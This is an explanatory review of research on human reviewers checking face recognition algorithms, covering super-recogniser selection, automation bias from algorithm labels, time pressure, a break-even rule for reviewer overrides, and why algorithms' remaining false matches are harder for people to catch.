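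Dunn and colleagues describe how the New South Wales Police Force in Australia looked for super-recognisers among its staff. It invited about 17,000 people to take three online tests of face matching and face memory, and about 1,600 completed all three. Fifteen of them, fewer than one in 100, met a strict criterion of scoring at least 1.7 standard deviations above the published average on every test. Fifty-four, or about one in 30, met a weaker criterion that required only the average of their three scores to be that high.

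Thirty-eight of the 54 then came to a laboratory for harder tests. Twenty-four stayed above the 1.7 mark in face matching, but 12 fell below it in both matching and memory. Such a drop is common when an employer selects people for very high scores, because some of those scores are partly due to luck. The people who had met the strict criterion held up better, and all of them did much better than ordinary participants.

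The laboratory tests included the candidate lists from the Australian passport study, of which review staff and untrained people had got just under half right. The 38 super-recognisers averaged 65.4%, and those who met the strict criterion averaged 73.4%. Selection raised accuracy far more than any of the training courses did, but even the strict-criterion group, who were among the best at recognising faces in a large police force, got more than a quarter of the lists wrong.

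In *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (2016), Robertson and colleagues found a similar advantage among four members of the Metropolitan Police's own team in London. The four averaged 95.8% on the Glasgow test, where the norm is 81.3%, and 90.3% on a harder test, where students averaged 73.6%. Four people are too few to show how well the whole team would do.

Testing staff costs little, but few people qualify. If the Australian figures held elsewhere, an agency with 100 reviewers could expect one to meet the strict criterion and three or four to meet the weaker one. It would then have to hire from outside or save these people for its most difficult cases.

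Examiners are scarce because their training takes years. At the pace of the proficiency test, one examiner would complete about 18 comparisons in an eight-hour day, while the passport review staff in Australia each got through about 60 candidate lists a day. Examiners can realistically check only a small share of such a workload.

### Do people know how good they are?

People's ratings of their own ability only weakly predicted their face-matching scores in a study by Kramer. Participants rated themselves on a 20-item questionnaire about recognising faces before they took a matching test. The correlation between self-rating and test score was 0.32, so self-ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Choosing staff by self-rating would be better than choosing at random, but far worse than testing them.

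People are bad at judging whether training has helped them. Of the staff who took the ineffective half-day course, 93% believed it had made them more accurate. In the 2021 experiments, 86% of the online participants who had learned to rely on the mouth and face shape thought they had improved, although their scores on the Glasgow test had fallen. A course that trainees rate highly may therefore be useless, and may leave them more confident in their mistakes.

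People judge their own accuracy better when they consider a particular answer. Jeckeln and colleagues asked 54 students to pick the odd one out from three photographs, two of which showed the same person. After every two sets, the students chose the one they felt more certain about, and this choice was related to accuracy. This comparison avoids the problem that some people call themselves "certain" more readily than others. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners and super-recognisers also have some insight into their own accuracy, even though super-recognisers use the confident ends of the scale much more than examiners do.

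Confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy in people who are poor at face matching. In Kramer's experiment, participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was smaller among weak matchers, who were too confident in their wrong answers. If officers refer only the cases they are unsure about to a specialist, the weakest officers will keep many of the cases they would get wrong.

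## What happens when reviewers see the algorithm's answer first?

In most of the tests described so far, people judged the faces without help, but an officer at the passport gates already knows the algorithm's answer. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people shown an algorithm's answer can still overrule it when it is wrong.

In each of their first two experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of which showed the same person. A coloured label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and unresolved on 20%, which stood for travellers whom a gate cannot identify by itself. All the students knew that most but not all of the labels were correct. The researchers asked the first group to ignore the labels and the second group to check each pair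 carefully before answering. The table shows the percentage of pairs the students judged correctly.

| Instruction and type of pair | Correct label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

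The students could not ignore the labels. Even in the first group, they were significantly less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones.

In the second group, a correct label on a different-person pair hardly improved accuracy, while a wrong one lowered it by 21 percentage points compared with an unresolved label. This is bad for border security, because a different-person pair labeled "same" corresponds to an impostor whom the gate has let through. Each student saw only three such pairs, so the 48% figure is imprecise.

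### Labels from a computer and from a person

Howard and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 376 volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs, because these errors suggested that they had misunderstood the task or did not know the celebrities. The other 343 judged 12 difficult pairs on paper, with no time limit, and rated their certainty on the seven-point scale described earlier.

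One group of 120 volunteers saw no labels, 103 saw labels that supposedly came from a computer, and 120 saw labels that supposedly came from a person. In the two groups that saw labels, each pair of faces had the label "same person" for half of the volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so any difference between the two halves' answers must come from the label, not the faces.

Volunteers accepted 25% of different-person pairs as the same person when the pair was labelled as the same person, 19% when there was no label, and 17% when the label read "different people". The labels also affected judgments of same-person pairs, of which volunteers accepted 72%, 70% and 66% respectively.

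The labels moved the average rating by only 0.39 points, but in the middle of the scale they shifted answers by a full step. The same degree of similarity led people to answer "not sure" with one label and "somewhat certain" that it was the same person with the other. The full step overstates the effect, because a small change in impression is enough to move someone out of "not sure".

The labels had almost the same effect whether volunteers were told they came from a person or a computer. Yet before the test, 18% of the human-label group said they did not trust other people to identify a person, while only 8% of the computer-label group said they did not trust computers to do so. The tendency to follow a machine's answer even when the evidence in view contradicts it is known as automation bias, but in this experiment people gave about as much weight to an answer from another person.

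### Diverted attention or a shifted criterion?

Fysh and Bindemann tentatively suggested that people may attend to the labels instead of the faces. Howard and colleagues argued that people examine the faces just as well but change how much similarity they require before answering "same". Diverted attention would lower sensitivity (d′), while a change in the required similarity would alter only the criterion (c), which should fall with the label "same person" and rise with "different people".

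Howard and colleagues' results fit a shifted criterion better. Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.38 with "different people" and 1.24 with "same person", and these differences were within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.16 without a label, 0.27 with "different people" and 0.05 with "same person", and the gap between the two labels was unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy across all the cut-offs on the scale (AUC) varied by less than 0.02.

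Fysh and Bindemann's percentages show much the same pattern when grouped by label. For the students who tried to ignore the labels, d′ comes to about 1.16 with "same", 1.08 with "different" and 1.04 with "unresolved". Their criterion differed by about 0.26 between "same" and "different", close to the 0.22 that Howard and colleagues found. For the students who checked each pair, the criterion differed by about 0.60, and d′ was slightly lower with "same" (0.99) or "different" (0.94) than with "unresolved" (1.14). The labels may have distracted this group a little, but these estimates are rough because the test contained only 15 different-person pairs.

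Sensitivity seems to fall much more when researchers group the results by whether the AI was right. For example, *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports lower sensitivity on pairs that an algorithm had misjudged. A shifted criterion would produce the same result, so this is not evidence of distraction. Wrong labels make people accept fewer same-person pairs and more different-person pairs, and both changes lower d′. Grouped this way, the figures from Howard and colleagues give a d′ of 1.54 for correct labels and 1.09 for wrong ones.

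*Verifying unfamiliar identities* (Trinh, Dunn and White, 2022) reports a similar shift with information that was irrelevant to the faces. Students first decided whether two names matched and then whether two faces did. Matching names were equally common before same-person and different-person pairs. Students were still more willing to answer that the faces matched after seeing matching names, but the names had no notable effect on sensitivity.

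People may still occasionally copy a label without judging the faces. If the volunteers in Maryland had judged the faces normally on 93% of pairs and copied the label on the other 7%, they would have accepted 25% of the different-person pairs labelled "same person" and 18% of those labelled "different people", which is almost exactly what they did. Copying would also have lowered the AUC somewhat, so a shifted criterion remains the better explanation, but group averages cannot rule out a little copying.

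The cause matters because it affects which remedies are likely to work. A reminder to look at the faces might help a distracted reviewer, but it would not help one who is already examining them and has become too willing to accept a match. Leaning towards an algorithm's answer can be reasonable, since an accurate algorithm's answer is good evidence, but it makes a reviewer least strict with the false matches she is supposed to catch.

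### Masks and warnings about errors

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues repeated the Maryland experiment with 150 new participants. For one group, they digitally added a mask to one face in each pair. Masks lowered accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70% and more than doubled the shift in the criterion. Participants' confidence did not fall, so they seemed unaware that they were relying more on the labels.

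In a second study with masked faces, the researchers told 162 people that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and 172 others that it was right 95% of the time. In both studies, its answers were random. The table shows how often participants mistook two different people for the same person, and how far the criterion shifted between the two labels.

| Condition | Accepted when label read "same person" | Accepted when label read "different people" | Shift in c |
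|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 21% | 16% | 0.21 |
| Mask | 33% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Mask, "95% accurate" | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |
| Mask, "65% accurate" | 29% | 24% | 0.16 |

Barragan and colleagues conclude that reviewers should know the algorithm can make errors, because the shift was smaller when participants had this information. The benefit for security is doubtful, though, because the warnings did little to help participants catch the algorithm's false matches. When the label wrongly read "same person", they still accepted about 30% of the pairs as matches. Most of the reduction in the shift came from pairs labelled "different people", which participants accepted more often than in the first study. The comparison is also between two separate studies, since everyone who saw masked faces in the second one received an accuracy figure.

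Kokje and colleagues found that stating the algorithm's accuracy had less effect. They showed 94 people the answers of a real algorithm that was right on about 93% of pairs. Depending on the condition, they described it as 95% accurate or 70% accurate, or gave no figure. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, either overall or on the pairs that the algorithm got wrong.

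Participants in the second mask study also lost trust in the algorithm as they worked, although nobody told them whether its answers were right and they had only their own impressions to judge it by. At the start, 69% said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. By the end, this fell to 53% among those who had read that the algorithm was 95% accurate and 45% among those who had read that it was 65% accurate. A reviewer who judges a good algorithm this way may lose trust in it because of cases she got wrong herself.

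Other kinds of difficulty do not seem to have the same effect as masks. When Trinh and colleagues coarsely pixelated one photograph in each pair, people became less accurate, but matching names did not influence them any more than before.

### Time pressure

Reviewers often have little time. Fysh and Bindemann note that one officer may have to monitor up to seven gates at once. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an initial answer, saw the answer of a simulated algorithm, which they knew was right on 92.3% of pairs, and then gave a final answer.

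Participants reversed 17.7% of their answers when they saw the faces for two seconds and 14.8% when they saw them for ten. Their first answers were less accurate when they had less time, so they disagreed with the algorithm more often and had more occasions to change their minds. The higher reversal rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the algorithm more when they were rushed.

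When the algorithm was wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% of its initial level with a two-second time limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the algorithm made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants were easiest to mislead when they were unsure. When the algorithm was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had been guessing, but only 7% of the time if they had felt "definitely" sure.

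Diverted attention cannot explain these changes. Participants had already judged the faces, which were no longer on the screen when the algorithm's answer appeared.

### Changing how and when the answer appears

An algorithm's verdict doesn't show how close a case was to the threshold, so adding the similarity score might help reviewers spot doubtful cases. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 75 people, who saw the verdict either alone or with a score from 0% to 100%. The scores raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and only because people did better on pairs that the algorithm had judged correctly. They also made people more certain of their answers. The scores did not help participants reject the algorithm's wrong verdicts, even though those verdicts tended to have scores near the threshold.

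Showing a score without a verdict may have a different effect. Kokje and colleagues report that in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller and colleagues, 2024), people's answers were less biased but no more accurate when they saw only scores.

Another option is to delay the answer. In *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared an immediate answer with three alternatives in three preregistered experiments, whose plans they had published in advance. In the first, participants could ask for the algorithm's verdict, and in the second, for a similarity score. In the third, they saw the verdict only if it contradicted an answer they had already given.

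None of these changes significantly affected overall accuracy, but they affected how often people agreed with the algorithm. Participants followed a verdict more often when they had asked for it, but followed the algorithm less often when they had asked for a score. They were also less likely to follow a verdict that contradicted their own first answer. This protected them from some of the algorithm's errors but led them to reject more of its correct answers. The algorithm was right on 92.5% of pairs, about twelve correct answers for every wrong one, so even a slight increase in distrust could cancel the benefit of catching more errors.

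### Other people's opinions and case information

Reviewers in a police investigation may also know what a colleague thinks or what a suspect has done before. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short clips in the style of security footage. After most clips, participants received a message that a super-recogniser had or had not matched the face to the next photograph. They then saw the photograph and gave their own answer.

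When the photograph showed the person in the clip, participants were right 82% of the time without a super-recogniser's opinion. A false report that a super-recogniser had ruled out a match lowered this to 76%. When the photograph showed someone else, a false report of a match lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. These effects were about the same for clear and poor footage.

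Curley and colleagues conclude that superior face recognition does not protect people from this bias, but their evidence is weak. Only one participant scored high enough on a face memory test to count as a super-recogniser, and scores on that test did not predict overall accuracy in the main task. The experiment shows that a super-recogniser's supposed opinion can sway ordinary people, but it does not show how super-recognisers themselves respond to such information.

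Case information may affect how reviewers judge candidate lists even more than the algorithm's scores do. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates, all presumably innocent look-alikes. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, with an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But they were equally likely to identify each of the three as the criminal.

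In the other search, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison when the crime took place, and one as having served in the military. Participants most often identified the candidate said to have committed similar crimes. Part of this result may be sensible, since a man in prison could not have committed the robbery. But a criminal history doesn't indicate whether two photographs show the same face, and a reviewer who lets it affect her comparison no longer provides independent evidence of identity.

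### How realistic were the experiments?

The algorithms in these experiments made far more errors than real ones do. The labels in Maryland were right only half the time, and even the real algorithm that Kokje and colleagues used was wrong on about one pair in 14. Barragan and colleagues note that modern commercial algorithms made no errors on the pairs in their test. People therefore had to correct invented errors, which were probably easier to notice than the look-alikes that a good algorithm gets wrong.

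Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment suggests that a better record would make people rely on an algorithm more. Another 30 students saw no wrong labels on the first 140 pairs, and after each of the first 70 they learned whether their answer was right. Some of the last 70 pairs had wrong labels. Accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. In the second experiment, these gaps were 18 and 22 points. The 39-point figure is very uncertain because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label.

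Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public. Passport officers might respond similarly, since in Sydney they were no better than the public at matching faces. Unlike the volunteers, though, they can suffer consequences for their mistakes. Forensic examiners differ more from the participants, because they can spend weeks or months on a comparison. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners who understand how an algorithm works may learn to make good use of its answers, but they did not test this.

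## Does human review make the final decision more accurate?

An accurate algorithm can prevent more reviewer errors than it causes. But an organisation that already has the algorithm and is deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer's final decisions would be more accurate than the algorithm's alone.

### The break-even rule

In sequential review, the reviewer affects the outcome only when she overturns a decision. When there are only two possible answers, overturning a decision either corrects an error or introduces one.

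Whether review improves accuracy depends on three rates. The AI's error rate, e, is the share of its decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, r, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Out of all decisions, the reviewer corrects a share e·r and introduces errors in a share (1 − e)·w.

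Change in accuracy = e·r − (1 − e)·w

Review improves accuracy only when this is above zero, which means that

w / r < e / (1 − e)

Suppose a system judges 82 of 84 pairs correctly, or 97.6%. A reviewer corrects one of its two errors but overturns 5% of its correct answers, or about four. The final score is about 79 out of 84, or 94%. To match the system's original score, she could overturn only one correct answer, or two if she caught both errors.

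This reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. A manager might well think she is doing a good job, though, because she accepts 95% of the system's correct answers and catches half of its errors.

An organisation can also apply the rule to part of its caseload. Biometric Update's *hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop* describes research by a group including David White, who led the Sydney passport studies. The group identified two certainty thresholds between which human review can improve accuracy. In the most recent test, about 2 to 2.5% of checks fell in this range. Review is more promising there because the algorithm is wrong more often. If it were wrong on one in five of these cases, a reviewer who caught half of the errors could overturn up to 12.5% of the correct answers without lowering overall accuracy.

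### When one kind of error is worse

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but admitting an impostor may be much worse than delaying an honest traveller. Suppose it is k times as bad, and an officer can only stop travellers whom the gate has admitted. If e is the share of those travellers who are impostors, her review is worthwhile when

w / r < k · e / (1 − e)

This can reverse the conclusion about the reviewer in the example. Suppose half of the 84 pairs show an honest traveller and half an impostor, and the system makes one error of each kind. It then admits 41 honest travellers and one impostor. If an officer checks only these 42 people, with the same catch and override rates as before, she will stop the impostor half the time and will stop two honest travellers on average. Accuracy falls, but her review is still worthwhile if admitting an impostor is more than about four times as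 bad as stopping an honest traveller.

If each kind of error does the same harm as before, having her check the 42 people the system refused is a bad idea. She would admit the one honest traveller half the time, but she would also admit two impostors. Checking refusals makes more sense at a real gate, where impostors are so rare that most refused travellers are honest.

Checking the people a gate has admitted is harder to justify when impostors are rare. If one in 10,000 of them is an impostor, the officer will stop about 1,000 honest travellers for every impostor she catches. That might be acceptable if each check takes a minute and the impostor is a wanted murderer. The agency should also consider raising the algorithm's threshold, which might stop as many impostors with less inconvenience to everyone else.

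A reviewer who improves accuracy can also do more harm than the algorithm alone, because some errors are more harmful than others. A police reviewer who finds ten true matches that the algorithm missed and wrongly declares three others makes seven fewer errors than the algorithm would have made alone, but she also turns three innocent people into suspects.

### Five experiments with a simulated system

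In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured people's accuracy with and without an algorithm's help. In five preregistered experiments, volunteers recruited online in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84 with the system's answer on the screen, and the researchers asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong. Control groups judged both sets alone, and their accuracy barely changed, so practice does not explain the improvement in the groups that had help.

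The system's answers came from a real neural network, which judged all 168 pairs correctly. To give people something to correct, the researchers reversed its answers on a few pairs. In most experiments, they chose the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold, because a real system would be most likely to get these wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each group of 38 to 53 people.

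| Condition | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People knew the system's accuracy | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| The same, and they saw similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| People knew the system's accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| People did not know its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| System made errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
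| System made errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| People knew the system's accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| People did not know its accuracy | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

All six groups with an accurate system improved, by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but they still scored well below the system itself. The system was a useful aid for someone whose job is to match faces, but an organisation that already had the system would have made worse decisions by adding these people.

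The first group in the table gave about 14 wrong answers out of 84, while the system gave two. On average, they must have overturned at least 12 of the system's 82 correct answers, even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time. Under the break-even rule, they could have overturned at most two correct answers without doing worse than the system.

Participants also followed the system when it was wrong. On the pairs it misjudged, their accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower for same-person pairs and 15 points lower for different-person pairs than that of people who judged the same pairs alone. These figures are imprecise because the system misjudged only four pairs in the experiment.

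People trusted the system both too little and too much. This can happen when a person gives the system's answer some weight but decides mainly by her own impression. She will overturn correct answers when she feels sure and accept wrong ones when she does not.

Seeing the system's similarity scores did not significantly increase participants' improvement, even though its two wrong answers had the scores closest to the threshold of 0.50 (0.45 and 0.55). A participant who reversed those two answers and accepted all the others would have made no errors, but participants didn't know this.

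The researchers expected people to outperform the system when it made errors on easy pairs. Without help, between 89% and 99% of people had judged each of these pairs correctly. But accuracy on these pairs fell when the system gave the wrong answer, and on average participants overturned about six more of the system's correct answers than its wrong ones. The statistical evidence that this group did worse than the system was weaker than for the other groups, but nothing suggested that the group did better.

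### Can people tell when a system is unreliable?

The system that was right only 54.8% of the time did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even when they had been told only that it would be correct on "most" trials. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can judge a system's accuracy to some extent by using it.

Average accuracy could have stayed about the same even if people had not noticed that the system was unreliable. In the experiment with the 97.6% accurate system, a correct answer from the system raised people's accuracy by an average of about 9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 10. If the unreliable system had influenced people just as strongly, the gains on the 55% of pairs it got right would have almost exactly cancelled the losses on the 45% it got wrong.

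Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, tested worse systems and varied the difficulty of the task. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 30 pairs of faces from either a normal set or a harder one. In most groups, participants answered, saw a machine's suggestion with its similarity score, and could then change their answer. The table shows the percentage of initial and final answers that were correct in each group of 20 people.

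| Machine's accuracy | Normal pairs, before | Normal pairs, after | Hard pairs, before | Hard pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 67% | 67% | 57% | 57% |
| 95% | 71% | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| 5% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 38% |

People helped by the 95%-accurate machine improved on both sets of pairs, but they gained slightly less on the hard pairs, where they had much more room to improve. On those pairs they scored 30 points below the machine.

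Anyone who notices that a machine is right only 5% of the time can reach 95% accuracy by doing the opposite of what it suggests. But people judging hard pairs followed such a machine often enough that their accuracy fell by 16 points. In a survey afterwards, people who had judged normal pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful, while those who had judged hard pairs rated good and bad machines almost the same. People therefore seem able to recognise a bad system only when they can do the task well enough to see its mistakes.

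The machine's errors may have been harder to spot than real ones. The researchers created each error by reversing the similarity score, so that 0.9 became 0.1, and a wrong answer could look as certain as a correct one.

They also tested machines whose accuracy changed over the 30 pairs. One started at 95%, fell to 50% and ended at 5%. On normal pairs, accuracy fell from 71% to 67% among people who received no warning, and from 70% to 69% among people who received a message each time the machine changed. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that a simple notice can prevent people from relying on a machine after it gets worse. A notice is easy to add, but a three-point difference between the declines in two groups of 20 people is weak evidence that it works.

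### How well could people and a system do together?

Signal detection theory puts an upper limit on how well two judges can do together. If their errors are independent and they combine their evidence perfectly, their joint sensitivity is

d′ (joint) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

In Carragher and Hancock's experiment with similarity scores, people alone had a d′ of 1.63 and the system had 3.96. If their judgments were independent, combining them could give a d′ of at most 4.28. The realistic limit is lower, because people and algorithms find some of the same pairs difficult. People using the system reached only 2.52, although they could have reached 3.96 by accepting every answer it gave.

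Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data from all five experiments. They compared participants' performance with several statistical models of how two judges might work together, some efficient and some very inefficient. The least efficient models matched the participants' performance most closely.

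If each participant in the first group had tossed a coin for every pair to decide whether to give their own answer or the system's, the group would have averaged 86.5%, three points more than it actually scored. In the other five groups with an accurate system, tossing a coin would have done about as well as the participants, or better.

Later studies have repeated the main result with other faces and algorithms. In the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, people were right on 65.3% of pairs before they saw the system's answer and 78.9% afterwards, while the system was right on 92.3%. Even with ten seconds to look at each pair, they reached only 79.8%.

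In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the researchers showed participants the unaltered answers of a real algorithm, which judged all 160 pairs correctly, and told them it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. No participant was as accurate as the algorithm. When an algorithm makes no errors, e is zero and the change in accuracy is −w, so a reviewer can lower accuracy but cannot raise it.

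### Trust, and the people who beat the system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested whether trust partly explains why some people use a system better than others. They asked 160 Americans to judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with a system that was right 95% of the time. Two of the system's four errors across the whole test were ones the real network had made. Participants' average accuracy was 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system.

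The published scores are detailed enough to calculate how often participants corrected the system's errors and how often they overturned its correct answers. They corrected an average of 1.11 of its two errors, a catch rate of about 56%. People judging the same kind of pairs without the system had been right on 78% of them. Participants also overturned about 7% of the system's 38 correct answers. At that catch rate, overturning more than about 3% makes the final decisions less accurate than the system's own.

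Before using the system, 130 people said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not. But those who trusted it corrected only 53% of its errors, while the others corrected 67%. The difference in correction rates is uncertain because each person saw only two errors.

Trust in the system seems to have helped mainly by stopping people from overturning correct answers. An organisation that judges reviewers by their overall accuracy may therefore reward those who catch the fewest errors. Eight participants matched the system's 95% accuracy by accepting every answer it gave, including both errors. They scored higher than the average participant, but their review did not make the system's answers any more accurate.

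Of the 160 participants, 37 scored higher than the system, and 15 of these made no errors. If everyone had caught the system's errors and overridden its correct answers at the average rates, luck would have produced only about three or four perfect scores, so participants probably differed in ability. Those who equalled or beat the system had averaged 85.7% when working alone, compared with 79.2% for the rest. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to have higher final scores. However, nobody tested the 15 again, and the results of the Australian super-recogniser search suggest that some of them would do worse a second time. The faces were also easier than the researchers had intended.

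Overconfidence doesn't explain why most participants did worse than the system. After working alone, they estimated their own accuracy at 64% on average, well below their real score. They put the system's accuracy at 88%, even though they had read that it was 95%. Almost four in five predicted they would score below 95% with its help. Reviewers can believe that a system is much more accurate than they are and still be sure that it is wrong about a particular pair of faces.

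### Can volunteers stand in for professionals?

Almost all of these participants were online volunteers who received a small payment, and Carragher and Hancock acknowledge that such volunteers may have taken the task less seriously than professionals would. The researchers removed people who failed simple checks, such as recognizing that Barack Obama and Donald Trump are different people. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues offered a 30% bonus to anyone who got more than 80% of the pairs right, but their participants still scored well below the accurate machine.

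The passport officers whom White and colleagues tested matched faces no better than students, but experience may change when reviewers overrule the system, which also affects the result of a review. Of the 30 people in the 2024 study who did not trust the system at first, 14 said after only 40 pairs that it had helped them. Staff who use an accurate system every day may come to trust it much more. They would then wrongly overrule it less often, but they might also catch fewer of its errors.

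The consequences of a mistake could lead professionals to stop more or fewer travellers than volunteers would. Officers who fear blame for admitting an impostor may stop more, while those who expect more blame for overruling the machine than for following it may stop hardly any.

*Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, compared professionals with novices. Both groups were less accurate when the AI gave wrong advice, and both trusted it less on those pairs of faces.

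## Why does review get harder as the algorithm improves?

In most of these experiments, researchers created the wrong answers by reversing an algorithm's correct ones or by making up the labels. At work, a reviewer has to catch the algorithm's own errors, which change as the algorithm improves. False matches become rarer, and those that remain involve people who look more alike. Both changes make the reviewer more likely to miss a false match.

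### Closer look-alikes

Some errors by face recognition algorithms are obvious to people. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a declared match between two faces that seem to be of different sexes. A reviewer should catch such errors easily, but a good algorithm with a strict threshold will make few of them.

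Edakoth and colleagues measured how well people detect the false matches that commercial algorithms make. They ran four algorithms of similar accuracy on 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and looked for pairs of different people, excluding twins, with high similarity scores. They sorted the pairs into three bands by how strict a threshold would have to be to reject them. A pair in the lower band would pass as a match at a threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000, but not at one set for one in 10,000. The medium band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the higher band from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

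The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people, three from each band, and the other three showed the same person on different days. The reviewers answered on the seven-point scale with no time limit, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The reviewers did not see the algorithm's answers, so the results measure how hard the errors are to notice without its influence.

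The table shows how often reviewers judged the two faces in a false match to be the same person. The figures for individual algorithms, labelled A to D, are calculated from the published values of d′ and c.

| Band | All | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Medium | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Higher | 21% | 17% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

Reviewers therefore caught about 92% of the false matches in the lower band and 79% in the higher band, so the share they missed more than doubled, from about 8% to 21%. Edakoth and colleagues misstate their own figures in their discussion, where they write that detection fell by more than half.

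Sensitivity (d′) was 1.81 in the lower band, 1.70 in the medium band and 1.24 in the higher band. The criterion (c) also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18. This probably reflects more similar faces, although the researchers interpret it as reviewers becoming less inclined to answer "different". The pairs appeared in random order, and reviewers did not know which band a pair came from. The same three same-person pairs also served as the comparison for all three bands, so when reviewers accepted more false matches, both d′ and c had to fall, with c falling half as much. From the lower band to the higher band, d′ fell by 0.57 and c by 0.28.

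The four algorithms differed in how easily people could catch their errors. In the higher band, reviewers missed 29% of algorithm C's false matches but 17% of those from A and D. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that organisations that rely on human review should consider this when choosing an algorithm. That is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four is weak because each percentage in the table for a single algorithm depends on just three pairs of faces, even though about 200 people reviewed each algorithm's pairs. Three different pairs might have changed the order. The difference between the bands is more convincing because all four algorithms showed it.

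### Is a stricter threshold still worth having?

Edakoth and colleagues describe harder review as an unintended consequence of strict security settings, but a stricter threshold also leaves far fewer errors to review. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it will produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would miss about 90 of them at the rates in the table. At one in 100,000, it will produce ten, and reviewers would miss about two. The stricter system is much safer, even though its reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. An agency should therefore not loosen its threshold to make review easier, but it should expect less from its reviewers after tightening the threshold.

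Some features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than they would be at work. All the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, with the face looking straight ahead. They also came from only about 2,000 people, and a database of millions will contain closer look-alikes. The researchers could not find enough false matches to test thresholds stricter than a false match rate of one in a million, which is the rate NIST used to compare algorithms on visa and border photographs. They expect people to do even worse on the false matches that would pass a stricter threshold. But they chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so a typical pair from the same band would probably have been easier.

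Candidate lists from database searches may also get harder for people to review as algorithms improve. Clothier and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Forensic Science International*, and Edakoth and colleagues cite their work as evidence that newer algorithms can have this effect. A better algorithm is more likely to put the right person on the list, but when that person isn't in the database, it can fill the list with strangers who look more like them, as White and colleagues suggested of the Australian passport lists.

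### What would it cost to check 10,000 matches?

Even in the higher band, untrained people caught about four in five of the algorithms' false matches. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that human review is valuable and expect trained examiners to do better.

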